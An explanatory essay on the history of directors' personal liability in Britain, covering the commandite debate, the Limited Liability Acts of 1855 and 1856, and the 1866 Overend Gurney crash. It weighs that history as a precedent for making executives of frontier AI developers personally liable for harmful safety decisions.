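# Personal liability for company directors in the nineteenth century and for AI executives today

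## What does it mean to make a director personally liable?

A company's shareholders elect its directors to run the business or to oversee those who run it. Directors do not ordinarily pay the company's debts. Personal liability covers the exceptions, when a director or senior manager must answer for the company's affairs with their own money or, under criminal law, with a fine or prison. People have long disagreed about how wide those exceptions should be. In 1867 the British Parliament allowed companies to give their directors unlimited liability for company debts, an option it repealed in the Companies Act 2006. The debate has resumed over artificial intelligence, with proposals to make executives of AI companies personally liable for harm that their models cause.

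### The company and the people around it

A company is a legal person, so it can own a factory, sign a lease and go to court in its own name. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) explains that this creates a separate pool of assets. The company's creditors have first claim on the pool, and a shareholder's private creditors cannot seize any part of it. When a company borrows £1,000, the company owes the money, and its shareholders and directors owe the lender nothing unless another rule or a promise makes them liable.

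Shareholders (called "members" in British statutes) put up the capital, take the profits and elect the board of directors. The board hires the executives, such as the chief executive, and checks what they do. The executives propose most decisions and carry them out. These roles are separate in law, but one person often holds more than one. A chief executive commonly sits on the board, and many small firms have shareholder-directors, who own shares and sit on the board.

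The people to whom the company owes money include some who chose to deal with it, such as lenders, and some who did not, such as a passer-by scalded when its boiler explodes. The passer-by has a claim in tort, a civil wrong such as negligence for which an injured person can claim damages without having had a contract.

Much of the case for personal liability rests on this difference. A lender who distrusts a company can refuse the loan, charge more interest, or ask the owner to guarantee repayment personally. Controlling shareholders often give banks such guarantees, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. The passer-by could do none of these things. Armour and colleagues therefore defend limited liability only for contracts, and doubt that it has much social value against people whom a company injures through negligence.

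Carney (1998), in *Limited Liability*, is more cautious about making shareholders pay. Lenders who press a company to take fewer risks may also protect strangers. And if the shareholders are numerous and scattered, making them liable might deter very little, because they monitor the company poorly. This second doubt applies less to directors and executives, because they make the company's decisions.

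### Limited liability, unlimited liability and partly paid shares

Limited liability means that a company's members can lose only what they paid or promised for their shares. Unlimited liability means having to pay a business's debts out of all one's private property. Under Part 1 of the Companies Act 2006, *General introductory provisions*, a company is limited if its constitution limits its members' liability, and unlimited if it does not. Unlimited companies still exist but are rare. LegalVision's *Limited vs unlimited company* reports 4,468 private ones on 31 March 2025, about 0.08% of the British register.

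The words "or promised" matter because a company can issue shares without collecting the full price at once. A buyer might take a £10 share, pay £4 and leave £6 owing. The share is then partly paid, and the company can later "call" for the rest. If the company fails, somebody winds it up, which means selling what it owns, collecting what others owe it and paying its creditors as far as the money goes. Under section 74 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, every member must contribute whatever the debts require, except that members of a company limited by shares contribute only the amount unpaid on their shares. The Companies Act 1862, as the Irish Statute Book prints it, had the same exception in almost the same words, so the arithmetic below applies to both Victorian and present-day companies.

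Limited liability in this sense protects members, though people often speak as if it also shielded directors. Wiss-Carline (2026), in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another*, reports that the UK Supreme Court rejected two directors' argument that it did. A director who owns no shares is free of the company's debts simply because the company, not the director, owes them.

### Four meanings of "personal liability"

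The phrase can mean at least four different things, and a person may face one of them without the others.

Making directors personally liable can mean making them pay the company's debts because of the office they hold. Section 60 of the *Companies (Consolidation) Act, 1908*, for example, allowed a limited company to state in its memorandum, the founding document, that its directors or managers would have unlimited liability. Anyone proposing a candidate for such a post had to disclose that liability, and the candidate had to receive written notice of it before starting work. Anyone who failed to give these warnings risked a fine of up to £100 and a claim for damages from the new director, who was still liable for the company's debts.

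The former section 75 of the Insolvency Act, *Directors, etc. with unlimited liability* (2002), sets out what such a director owed. Besides anything due on his shares, he had to contribute as if he were a member of an unlimited company. Unless the company's articles provided otherwise, he owed this contribution only if a court found it necessary to meet the company's debts and the costs of winding up. A director who had left office a year or more before the winding up began owed nothing extra, and no director was liable for debts the company took on after he left. Liability did not depend on fault, so a director who had voted against a disastrous loan owed as much as one who had pushed it through. In this report, "unlimited-liability director" means a director liable on these terms.

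By contrast, a director who is liable for his or her own wrong pays damages directly to the victim, whether or not the company is solvent. The leading British authority concerns a family clothing company that sold goods under the name Santa Monica Polo Club. A court found that the company had infringed the trade marks of Beverly Hills Polo Club. The company became insolvent, so the trade mark owners pursued two of its directors, a brother and sister. Trade mark infringement is a tort of strict liability, which means the company was liable however careful it had been. The courts had to decide whether the directors were strictly liable too.

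In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court decided that a brother and sister were not personally liable for a wrong committed by the company they directed. The ordinary law of tort applies to directors, so a director who procures the company's wrong, or joins with it in a common plan to commit it, can be liable alongside it. But the director must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even where the company's own liability is strict, and nobody had proved that the brother and sister knew them. Leung, in *Directors' Liability to Third Parties*, still wonders whether the court has made directors liable too broadly and will deter them from bold decisions that would benefit the company.

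Liability of this kind is mostly fault-based, meaning it arises only if the person did something wrong, such as acting carelessly or dishonestly. It also tends to fall only on the people closest to the act. Carney's survey gives the general rule that managers are not liable for their subordinates' acts unless they actively take part, although some American regulatory statutes make them liable for failing to supervise.

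A director may also have to repay the company itself. Under sections 170 and 174 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe their general duties to the company, including the duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must meet the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected in that job, plus any special knowledge they actually have. Official notes to the Act list the possible consequences of breaking a duty of loyalty: compensation for the company's loss, return of its property, surrender of profits to the company, or cancellation of a contract in which the director hid an interest. Directors must also have regard to the effect of the business on the community and the environment, but they owe this duty to the company too, so a neighbour harmed by the business cannot sue for breach of it.

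Lastly, directors can face criminal punishment. The British government's guidance for directors, *Running a limited company*, warns that those who neglect their responsibilities may be fined, prosecuted or banned from acting as a director. Some offences are routine administrative failures. According to ICAEW's *Consequences of breach of directors' responsibilities*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, failing to keep the company's registers or make its filings can be an offence by the company and by every officer in default. Criminal penalties are meant to punish and deter, and a fine does not go to whoever suffered the harm.

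The Victorian proposal was mainly to make directors liable for the company's debts because they held office, as in the French commandite partnership, whose managers had unlimited liability while its passive investors did not. Most proposals for AI executives concern damages for the executive's own wrong, or criminal punishment. Both ideas are called "personal liability", so it is easy to cite the older one in support of the newer without noticing that they differ in what triggers the liability and who benefits from it. In either case, a director may pay nothing on a judgment if it is covered by insurance or indemnification (the company's payment of its own managers' legal costs or damages).

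### A company that owes £150,000

Take a company with 10,000 shares of £10 each, on which the shareholders have so far paid £4. It fails. It has assets of £20,000 and debts of £150,000. The liquidator, the person who winds it up, calls for the remaining £6 a share and raises £60,000. With the assets, that makes £80,000, and £70,000 of debt is still unpaid. (The sums ignore the cost of the winding up and assume that every shareholder pays the calls and that all creditors rank equally.)

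Suppose there are five directors and each owns 200 shares. Compare one of them with an outside investor who also owns 200.

| Whose liability is unlimited? | Outside investor's total loss | Each director's total loss | Creditors' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | £2,000 | £2,000 | £70,000 |
| The directors' only | £2,000 | £16,000 | Nothing, if the directors can pay |
| Every member's | £3,400 | £3,400 | Nothing, if the members can pay |

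If everyone's liability is limited, the creditors bear the whole £70,000 shortfall. They get £80,000 for debts of £150,000, or about 53p in the pound. The investor and the director have each lost the full price of their shares, £800 at the start and £1,200 in calls, but they can keep their houses.

If only the directors have unlimited liability, they must pay the £70,000. Split equally, that is £14,000 each, on top of the £2,000 that each has lost as a shareholder. The outside investor's position does not change, which was the attraction of the scheme. The equal split is a simplification, because each director is liable for as much as is needed to pay the debts. If two of the five are penniless, the other three must pay about £23,333 each.

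If every member's liability is unlimited, members must pay another £7 a share to cover the £70,000. The investor with 200 shares pays £1,400 more, and so does each director. This is much less than the directors' £14,000 because the debt is spread over many more shares, but there is no limit on what a member can owe. If the holders of half the shares cannot pay, the rest owe £14 a share, and an investor who never attended a meeting may have to cover another member's portion.

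The creditors lose nothing only if the directors can pay in full, and the directors may not have enough money. If the five directors can find only £40,000 between them after meeting their calls, the creditors still lose £30,000. In practice, even unlimited liability is limited to what a person owns. Someone who owns too little to pay the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof. Had the company owed £15 million, even the full £70,000 from the directors would have covered less than 0.5% of the debt.

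The example also shows how liability for a company's debts differs from liability for a wrong. Suppose £30,000 of the £150,000 is damages the company owes to a family injured by its boiler, and the rest is bank loans. If everyone's liability is limited, the family and the bank both recover 53p in the pound, which gives the family £16,000, though only the bank had a chance to charge for the risk. Now suppose one director ordered the boiler fired, knowing that its safety valve was broken. The family can claim from that director whatever the company has not paid them, even if the company's constitution has no clause about unlimited liability. The bank has no share in that claim, and the four directors who didn't know about the valve owe the family nothing. If all five had been unlimited-liability directors, the other four would have had to pay too, and the bank would have benefited as well as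 the family.

### Executives and AI models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety decision is a choice about training, testing, securing, releasing, delaying or withdrawing a model, or using it internally. Executives also make many ordinary business decisions, such as leasing offices, which are not safety decisions. A chief executive makes a safety decision when, for example, she approves a release although the testing team has asked for two more weeks to find out whether the model will help intruders break into hospital networks.

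Model-level harm is harm that comes from how a model was trained, tested, secured or released, and not only from what one customer did with it. It would be model-level harm if unconnected criminals in several countries used the model from that Monday release to shut down hospitals, and the unfinished tests would have revealed the danger. If a clinic connects a sound model to its drug dispenser against the developer's instructions and a patient falls ill, the harm comes from the clinic's use of the model.

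Like the family beside the boiler, the people in those hospitals lent the developer nothing and agreed no terms with it. But the Victorian reformers were mainly concerned with a company's unpaid debts, which they wanted its managers to cover whether or not the managers were to blame. The question here is whether that history, including what became of the option after 1867, is a sound precedent for making the executives of frontier developers personally liable when their safety decisions cause harm.

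## Why did Victorian reformers want managers, but not investors, to bear unlimited liability?

In 1850 an Englishman who took a share of a firm's profits was generally liable for all its debts, even if he had never visited it. Lawyers traced the rule to an eighteenth-century case, *Waugh v. Carver*. An Act of 1844 let companies register with the state but left their members with unlimited liability. To limit their members' liability, companies needed a private Act of Parliament or a royal charter. They had to apply for charters to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, which granted them to 65 enterprises between 1844 and 1853, according to *Wealth Makes Worship* (Taylor, 2002), a thesis on British attitudes to companies.

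Many critics of the rule wanted Britain to copy the French commandite partnership, which limited the liability of investors but not of managers. Taylor calls this by far the most popular model of limited liability before 1855. Managers who were partners already had unlimited liability, so the reform would have changed only the investors' position.

### How the commandite worked

A commandite partnership had two kinds of partner. The managers, or *gérants*, ran the business and were liable for its debts with everything they owned. The backers, or *commanditaires*, each put in a fixed sum, took an agreed share of the profits and could lose only what they had put in. Suppliers could check a register of each backer's contribution before giving credit. In return for this limit on their liability, French law forbade the backers to interfere in management at all, as the philosopher and economist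 John Stuart Mill explained to English readers in *The Principles of Political Economy*.

If the firm failed, its creditors first took whatever was left in the business, including the investors' contributions. If that wasn't enough, the managers paid the rest out of their own property. The investors got nothing back until the creditors had been paid in full.

Mill thought this order of payment made creditors safer than they would be if the backer had lent the firm his money. Suppose a firm fails with £6,000 of assets and debts of £10,000 to its suppliers, after a backer put in £5,000. If the backer is a *commanditaire*, the suppliers share the whole £6,000, or 60p in the pound, and the manager owes them the other £4,000. If he had lent the £5,000, he would be a creditor too, and the firm would owe £15,000. Its assets would cover only 40p in the pound, and the manager would owe £6,000 to the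 suppliers and £3,000 to the backer.

France had another form, the *société anonyme*, in which every member had limited liability. Promoters needed the approval of the Conseil d'État to set one up. Mill complained that the administrators on this body knew little of industry and thought their job was to restrain it.

Supporters of the commandite could point to its long record abroad. In June 1854 Robert Collier, a Liberal MP, moved a resolution for reform in the Commons. In his speech, reported in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he credited the system with the commercial success of Florence, Genoa and Venice and traced its spread to France, Holland, Germany, Russia and the United States. These examples showed that the commandite was compatible with prosperity, but they were little evidence that it caused it.

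The record in Ireland was less encouraging. The Irish Parliament had offered limited liability to non-acting partners in 1782, hoping to bring in capital and create jobs. Taylor reports that 274 partnerships registered from 1800 to 1817, but only 39 from 1836 to 1853. One witness told the Royal Commission of 1854 that the Act was a dead letter, because its wording was so loose and the courts so hostile that no lawyer would advise a client to use it. We can't tell from the registration figures whether the managers of these partnerships were any more careful than others.

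### The case for copying it

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that people who manage other people's money will be careless with it. *Limited Liability, Rights of Control and the Problem of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Ireland, 2010) shows that his view shaped British policy on companies well into the nineteenth century. Managers who stand to gain a great deal from a gamble, but to lose only part of their fortunes, may gamble too much. Mill reported this as the usual objection to companies in which everyone's liability was limited. He didn't think it strong enough to justify banning them, and he said it had no force against the commandite, because everyone who took part in directing the firm was liable with his whole fortune. The reformers hoped that managers who could lose their houses would read the accounts and turn down reckless contracts.

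Reformers wanted to spare investors because they lacked knowledge of the business and power over it. Collier asked the Commons to consider a widow whose annuity rose and fell with the profits of her late husband's firm. She had contracted none of its debts, and its creditors had probably never heard of her, yet the law treated her as a partner, as it did a clerk whose salary depended on the profits. Collier argued that nobody should have to pay a debt contracted by another person unless he had authorised that person to contract it or had let others think he had.

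Edward Cardwell, who ran the Board of Trade from December 1852, disagreed. In a memorandum to the Cabinet, which Taylor summarises, he said that shareholders were responsible for electing honest managers, and that a law protecting innocent shareholders would leave innocent creditors more exposed. His reply is fair for five partners who meet every month, but a widow with an annuity, or several hundred shareholders in a distant mine, would find it much harder to ensure that their managers were honest.

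Reformers also wanted people with small savings to be able to invest. Robert Slaney, a backbench Liberal, chaired a Commons committee in 1850 on the savings of the middle and working classes and another in 1851 on the law of partnership. A solicitor called Duncan told the 1851 committee that five or six gentlemen had wanted to back a patented invention in Liverpool, but all withdrew for fear of what each called "the cursed partnership law". Mill, who quotes this evidence, cared most about associations of working people, which he thought could free labourers from dependence on employers.

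Mill, borrowing from the French economist Charles Coquelin, argued that the commandite was especially attractive to inventors. An inventor could rarely find an ordinary partner, since few people would stake everything they owned on an untried machine. If he formed a company, the other shareholders might replace him as manager. In a commandite he had their capital and stayed in charge. In Hansard's *Limited Liability Bill*, one opponent of the 1855 bill said that Matthew Boulton had made James Watt's fortune, and that under the new law Watt would have fallen into the hands of "a few ignorant donkeys" who knew nothing about his engines. This objection is weak against a commandite, whose backers have no say, though it may be a good one against a company whose shareholders elect the board.

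Several reformers thought that unlimited liability drove away the wrong people, an argument that also weakened their own case. Henry Morley, writing in *Household Words* in 1850, complained that it kept sensible people out of the management of valuable projects and let reckless ones in. Collier said that Cornish and Devon mining companies had been left to adventurers with nothing to lose. They were attacking the old law, which made investors and managers alike liable without limit, but a commandite could also deter the wrong people because its managers still bore that liability. A cautious man with a large fortune might refuse to manage one, while a man with no fortune risked very little by accepting.

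Mill is an awkward authority for anyone who wants to force managers to bear unlimited liability. He thought the English ban on the commandite was indefensible and wanted people to be free to choose it, but he also defended companies that limited every member's liability, provided they published their accounts. He doubted that England needed the commandite as badly as Coquelin said France did, because the English formed companies so readily.

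### Those who wanted everyone to stay liable

Cardwell disliked both limited liability and the job of deciding who should have it. The Cabinet could not agree, and in February 1853 it resorted to a Royal Commission, which sent questionnaires to merchants, bankers, lawyers and others. Taylor counted 74 replies on whether companies should have limited liability as of right or only with the state's permission.

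| Who replied | As of right | Only with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants and manufacturers | 17 | 18 |
| Bankers | 2 | 13 |
| Lawyers | 9 | 5 |
| Academics, MPs and bankruptcy commissioners | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

The count covers only companies, and some of the 36 opponents would have allowed limited liability in partnerships. The 38 who wanted some limit on liability disagreed about its form. Many wanted the commandite, while others wanted shareholders to be liable for two or three times the value of their shares, or to return the past six years' profits if the company failed. So when Taylor calls the commandite the most popular model, he means among these 38, who were barely half of those who replied.

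Five of the eight commissioners advised against any general change. They would have reserved limited liability for undertakings too large for a private partnership and for local improvements that did not attract rich investors. Two commissioners, the barrister George Bramwell and the merchant Kirkman Hodgson, supported limited liability. The eighth, James Anderson, would have allowed only loans whose interest varied with the firm's profits.

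The case for the old law was partly moral. The economist J. R. McCulloch, quoted by Paddy Ireland, held that Providence had arranged the world with "every man being personally answerable to the utmost extent for all his actions". Cardwell argued that when a firm fails somebody must lose, and it ought to be those who had the chance of profit. This principle rules out the commandite as well as general limited liability, because a *commanditaire* also takes profits. Supporters of the commandite therefore had to argue that liability should follow control, and that a share of the profits was not enough to justify it.

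There was also an economic case for unlimited liability. Britain had become the richest manufacturing country in the world with ordinary partnerships, and most manufacturers could pay for expansion out of their own profits. The commissioners feared that traders who still bore unlimited liability would face unfair competition from those who did not. Collier called this the old argument against free trade, and he was right that accepting it would protect existing firms at the expense of their customers. But McCulloch, Cardwell and the banker Lord Overstone were free traders, so we can't dismiss the defenders of unlimited liability as protectionists. Overstone also complained that two or three well-placed writers could create a false appearance of public opinion. He had some grounds for this, since Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the 1856 bill, had been writing leading articles for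 *The Times* in favour of limited liability and abusing those who opposed it.

The lawyer Edward Cox made a broader objection in 1855, that limited liability capped what people paid for their wrongs as well as for their debts.

### Freedom of contract

Others would have let anyone limit their liability, including managers. Bramwell told the Royal Commission that a community does best when its members can use their talents and industry as they please. He argued that people would form limited companies if they proved useful, and that otherwise the permission would go unused and harm nobody. Lord Palmerston, by then Prime Minister, told the Commons in July 1855 that the question was simply one of free trade against monopoly, and some members shouted "No, no!"

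Lowe made this argument most fully in a speech on 1 February 1856, recorded in Hansard. He said that people had a right to use their own property and make what contracts they liked, as long as they committed no fraud. A limited company disclosed publicly that it was limited, so anyone who disliked the terms could deal elsewhere. In his view, the state had no business protecting people who could protect themselves.

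He dismissed the commandite in a few sentences, saying that it did not suit English habits and would require a new law of partnership. He proposed instead that a person who advanced money to a trader for a share of the profits should not become liable as a partner. This would have given small firms much of what the French had, since the trader would still have been liable without limit, but it would not have made company directors liable.

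In a remark about small businesses, Lowe said he did not want a man trading on his own account to be able to call himself a corporation, because creditors would never know whether they were dealing with the man or the company. But he saw nothing inconsistent in limited liability for a director or manager, who acted as an agent for others.

The main difficulty in applying the French model to a company is that shareholders appoint the directors and can replace them. A *gérant* owned the business, and the law barred his backers from interfering. A director with a *gérant*'s liability would therefore bear an owner's risk without an owner's security. Reformers could reply that directors usually controlled the company, whatever their legal status, and that shareholders rarely used their power. That reply is much stronger for a founder who holds most of the votes than for a director whom the rest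 of the board outvotes.

Lowe also argued that fraudsters preferred unlimited liability because they had little to lose and wanted a long list of rich shareholders whose fortunes would persuade people to lend. Mill cited similar evidence from the 1851 committee that companies known to be reckless could still obtain large amounts of credit if their members were wealthy. This is a good argument against making every shareholder liable, but a much weaker one against the commandite. Lenders to a commandite could rely only on the managers' fortunes and the money already in the firm, so a swindler with no property could not use his investors' personal fortunes to attract loans.

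### Lenders and strangers

Nearly all these arguments concern people who chose to deal with the firm. Mill defined the third parties whom the law might protect as those who had transactions with the company, and replied that nobody was obliged to deal with it. Collier considered whether limited liability might hurt the partners, their creditors or the public. In discussing the public, he covered competing traders and the price of goods but did not mention people whom the business might injure.

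The argument from freedom of contract depends entirely on this choice. As Collier pointed out, a supplier can charge more to cover the risk. But a passer-by scalded by a boiler cannot, and publishing the accounts does not help him. Bankers had the most opportunity to set their own terms, yet 13 of the 15 in the table wanted to keep the state's veto. They may have doubted that bargaining was enough protection, or they may not have wanted new competitors.

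Lowe's complaint about hidden partners also assumes that the creditor chose to lend. He thought it unjust to take a sleeping partner's estate to pay a creditor who had not known the partner existed, because the creditor had not relied on that estate when lending. The scalded passer-by made no loan, so Lowe's reasoning is no guide to what the passer-by should be able to claim, or from whom.

The argument that liability makes managers careful does not require a willing lender. A manager who will be ruined if the firm fails has a reason to avoid any disaster big enough to make it fail, whether the cause is a foolish loan or an exploding boiler. But the commandite gives him this reason only when the harm would exceed what the firm can pay. If an accident costs £2,000 and the firm has £10,000 to spare, the firm pays, and the manager loses only through his share of the business. He also has no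 reason to fear harm that no court would make the firm pay for. So his care for strangers depends on whether the law gives them a claim, how much they can claim, and how close the firm is to failure.

Cardwell's principle that those who take the gains should bear the losses, and McCulloch's belief in personal responsibility, also support an injured stranger's claim at least as well as a bank's. But they apply to investors as well as managers, so they support the old law rather than the reformers' division between the two. Collier's rule of authority does separate managers from investors, but he framed it for debts, to identify who agreed to a loan. A manager may have authorised the purchase of a boiler without authorising anyone to fire it with a broken valve.

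### The Acts of 1855 and 1856

The debate on Collier's motion had shown that most of the MPs who spoke favoured limited liability, regardless of the Royal Commission's view. Palmerston's government introduced two bills in June 1855. One, which would have extended limited liability to small partnerships, failed in the Commons. The other, the Limited Liability Bill, won its main vote there by 121 to 40. It reached the Lords nine days after their own deadline, but won two votes there by 38 to 14 and 28 to 11 and became law on 14 August. It applied to all of a company's members alike, so directors had the same limit on their liability as passive shareholders.

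The Lords insisted on some safeguards. At least 25 shareholders, together holding three-quarters of the capital, had to sign the company's deed, and each had to have paid up 20% of their shares. But the Lords rejected a minimum capital of £10,000.

Historians explain the outcome in several ways. Djelic (2013), in *When Limited Liability was (Still) an Issue*, describes an unlikely coalition of people who wanted to free working men and people who wanted to free capital, in which the latter prevailed. Paddy Ireland attributes the change to the growing influence of people who lived on their investments, and notes that manufacturers had shown little interest in it. Taylor adds that the government, widely blamed for mismanaging the Crimean War, was anxious to have a reform to show for the session. He also finds that 157 MPs had subscribed to railway schemes by the end of 1845, and thinks such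 holdings made the Commons less afraid of companies.

These reasons explain why Parliament limited investors' liability, but they do less to explain why it also limited managers' liability, when so many reformers had asked for a system that kept managers fully liable. The simplest explanation is that the commandite was a type of partnership, while the ministers who drafted the bill started from existing company law, in which charters and railway Acts already limited every member's liability.

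Lowe's bill of 1856 removed the safeguards in the 1855 Act. He told the Commons that 142 companies had applied under the Act and only eight had obtained limited liability, partly because a commercial crisis had kept many from paying up their capital. He thought the rules stopped honest promoters but not dishonest ones, who needed only two people to declare falsely that the money was there. Under the similar rules of 1844, promoters had bought sham shareholders' signatures for a shilling or a pint of beer. That was good evidence against the 1844 rules, but the 1855 safeguards had been in force for less than six months, too short a time to show whether they would keep out bad companies. Lowe preferred to let companies form freely, make them publish their affairs, and give the courts powers to deal with extravagance and roguery afterwards.

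The Manchester Chamber of Commerce petitioned the Lords against the bill, pointing out that much of the evidence in favour of limited liability had come from people who had observed the commandite, in which managers were fully liable. This was a strong objection, because witnesses who had seen such firms prosper could not say what would happen if nobody was fully liable.

The bill passed anyway, as the Joint Stock Companies Act 1856 (Irish Statute Book). It let any seven people form a limited company by signing a memorandum and registering it, provided that the company's name ended in "Limited". Banks and insurers were excluded until Acts of 1858 and 1862. If a limited company failed, section 61 of the 1856 Act made directors, like other shareholders, liable only for the amount unpaid on their shares.

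Section 14 made one exception. Directors who paid a dividend when they knew that the company was insolvent, or that the payment would make it insolvent, became liable for its debts, but only up to the amount of the dividend. If they paid out £5,000 and the company failed owing £50,000, its creditors could recover at most £5,000 from them. A director was not liable if he had been absent or had filed a written objection. A *gérant* would have owed the whole shortfall, even if he had known nothing and done nothing wrong.

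## What did Parliament do about directors after the crash of 1866?

In May 1866 Overend, Gurney and Company, one of the best-known firms in the City of London, stopped paying its debts less than a year after it became a limited company. More than 200 other companies collapsed within three months. The Acts of 1855 and 1856 had given directors the same limited liability as other shareholders, and some MPs and lawyers now wanted to take it away. After an inquiry in 1867, Parliament passed an Act that let each company decide whether its directors would keep limited liability.

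### The failure of Overend, Gurney

Overend, Gurney was a discount house, which bought bills of exchange (merchants' written promises to pay) for less than their face value and collected the full sum when they fell due. Each year in the 1850s it handled bills worth about half the national debt. *The demise of Overend Gurney* (Sowerbutts, Schneebalg and Hubert, 2016) traces its ruin to the loans it began making around 1860 to shipping lines, ironworks, railways and plantations. In some cases nobody seriously checked that the borrower's security existed. By 1865 the firm was losing £500,000 a year on average, although bill broking still earned it £200,000. Its debts exceeded its assets by £4 million to £5 million.

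In July 1865 the partners turned the firm into a limited company and offered shares to the public. There were 100,000 shares of £50 each. Buyers paid £15 and owed the other £35 if the company called for it. The prospectus mentioned that the old partners guaranteed the company against loss on what it took over, but left out the bad loans. A separate deed put a time limit on the guarantee, and hardly anyone went to the solicitors' office to read it. The new directors decided they didn't need an accountant to look at the books.

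On 9 May 1866 Overend, Gurney asked the Bank of England for help. Kirkman Hodgson, one of the two royal commissioners who had supported limited liability in 1854, led the team that inspected the books. The Bank refused, and the company closed its doors the next afternoon. Its shareholders eventually had to pay another £25 a share. Someone who had bought 100 shares at the start for £1,500 owed a further £2,500.

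A shareholder, Adam Thom, prosecuted the directors for conspiring to defraud the public of £3 million. The Lord Mayor of London committed them for trial, and each had to find sureties for £10,000. The government would not contribute to the cost of the prosecution. According to Hansard for June 1869, the Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, said the Cabinet saw nothing to distinguish the case from an ordinary fraud, which "the sufferers themselves" had to prosecute.

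The trial began on 13 December 1869 and ended with every defendant acquitted. *Trial of the Overend and Gurney Directors* (1870), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, the *Grey River Argus*, describes cheering so loud that the Lord Chief Justice could not stop it. It also quotes *The Times*, which called the verdict right but the directors' conduct highly censurable, because they had led the public to buy an insolvent business in the belief that it was solvent. *The Spectator* called their conduct "morally most culpable", though not fraudulent.

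The civil courts did not help the shareholders either. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), a man who had been forced to contribute almost £100,000 towards the company's debts sued the directors over the prospectus. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he had bought his shares in the market and had not relied on the prospectus. The old partners did lose heavily, and some were ruined, but that was because they had signed a guarantee.

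### Watkin's motion

Before the prosecution, on 5 March 1867, Edward Watkin, a Liberal MP and a director of several railways, asked the Commons for a committee on limited liability. He said that 266 limited companies were in liquidation, with a combined nominal capital of £100 million. He also showed that the law let seven people register a company with a stated capital of £500,000 by taking one share each, worth a farthing (a quarter of a penny). They would risk less than twopence between them and, unless the company's articles said otherwise, would also be its directors.

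Watkin thought limited liability sound in principle, but he complained, in Hansard's report of the speech, that a company's managers had no more at stake than those who merely invested in it. He preferred the French commandite, whose managers had unlimited liability. He said that many English companies had been "rotten from the first", that their promoters had floated them on false representations, and that such things "could not happen" if directors and promoters had unlimited liability.

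Overend, Gurney was the failure on everyone's mind. Between 1860 and 1865 its partners made the loans that ruined it, even though they were liable for its debts with everything they owned. Unlimited liability did not make them careful, and it gave them a strong reason to sell the business to the public before it failed. They also found ways to protect some of their property. Several of them were partners in a family bank in Norwich, and just over two weeks before the crash the family moved that bank into a new partnership that left out the men liable under the guarantee.

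Watkin could have replied that he meant the flotation, when the partners needed respectable outsiders to join the board. If those outsiders had faced a share of several million pounds of debt, they would surely have paid an accountant to read the books. This is the best case for his proposal, but it assumes that the outsiders were solvent and did not know what the books showed. A promoter who already owes more than he can pay loses nothing by accepting more liability.

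David Salomons, a Liberal MP and London alderman, supported an inquiry but not the French system. He said that managers who bore all the liability would also expect to control all the capital, and that handing a company to one or two *gérants* would be going "from the frying pan into the fire". Sir Stafford Northcote, the Conservative President of the Board of Trade, agreed to a committee only because Watkin did not mean to attack the principle of limited liability.

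### What the witnesses proposed

Watkin chaired the committee, which sat from March to May 1867. Its members included Kirkman Hodgson, Robert Lowe, who had introduced the 1856 bill, and two other leading Liberals, George Goschen and William Forster. It heard 17 witnesses, mostly lawyers, financiers, merchants and company directors. Nearly all favoured limited liability, and many earned a living from it, yet several still wanted directors to bear more of the risk.

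Charles Wordsworth, a barrister who had written a textbook on company law, said that directors could cause shareholders great expense while suffering no more, in proportion, than any other shareholder. A committee member asked whether the same wasn't true of every paid agent. Wordsworth replied that a private employer watches his agent, whereas the shareholders of a large company cannot act together well enough to control their directors. This is also a reply to Edward Cardwell's argument in the 1850s that shareholders were responsible for electing honest managers.

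Wordsworth proposed, among other remedies, making directors personally liable when they acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside the company's purposes. Goschen objected that business operations shade into one another, and that shareholders and directors would argue endlessly about where one purpose ended and another began. Promoters could also avoid such a rule by defining a company's purposes broadly. Watkin had told the Commons about Barned's Bank, whose articles listed its purposes and then added any others that the directors might choose. Lord Romilly, the judge in the case, said this was almost equal to letting a bank take up brewing.

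Goschen's objection does not apply to the simpler proposal of Thomas Webster, another lawyer, that managers should have unlimited liability. A court applying Webster's rule has to find out only who held office and how much of its debt the company cannot pay. The rule is easy to apply because the court need not decide whether anyone acted improperly, but managers can be liable even if they were not at fault.

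Edmund Church, a court official, wanted promoters to buy a substantial number of shares and pay a deposit on them, so that only people with some money could start a company.

Romilly, who as Master of the Rolls was one of the country's senior judges, suggested giving managers double or treble the liability of their shareholders, which fell between limited and unlimited liability. This most naturally means that a director could lose two or three times the full price of his shares. On that reading, a director with 500 shares of £10 could lose £10,000 or £15,000, while one with 20 shares could lose £400 or £600.

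| Rule | Most that a director with 500 shares can lose | Most that a director with 20 shares can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limited liability | £5,000 | £200 |
| Double liability | £10,000 | £400 |
| Treble liability | £15,000 | £600 |
| Unlimited liability | Everything he owns | Everything he owns |

If each has so far paid £4 a share, the first has paid £2,000 and could owe another £13,000 under treble liability. That is a large loss, but he would know the limit when he took the job, and a man with £30,000 could accept it without risking his house. Under unlimited liability he could lose everything. Romilly's rule would therefore have been less likely than unlimited liability to deter careful, wealthy directors. American law applied a similar rule to the shareholders of many banks.

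The weakness of this liability is that it depends on how many shares a director owns rather than how much power he has. The two directors in the table may have the same vote on the board, yet one risks 25 times as much as the other. Directors could reduce their liability by selling shares, which would also leave them with less to gain from running the company well. To prevent this, Parliament would have had to require a minimum shareholding, like the one Church wanted for promoters.

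The rule would also have raised little money in a bad failure. The company described earlier still owed £70,000 after every call on its shareholders. Its five directors each held 200 shares of £10. Double liability would have raised at most £10,000 more from them, and treble liability at most £20,000.

### Fools and wise men

Forster told Romilly that his plan was "an interference with the freedom of trade". Lowe asked him whether, in protecting foolish people, he was not "making fetters for wise ones". Both objections depend on shareholders being able to judge the directors' terms and go elsewhere if they disliked them. The evidence for this was mixed. Edward Curzon, who ran the companies register, said that people searched its records all day long. But Webster said that shareholders signed articles of association "like sheep", and William Drake had seen them arrive by the hundred and sign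 a deed without looking at it.

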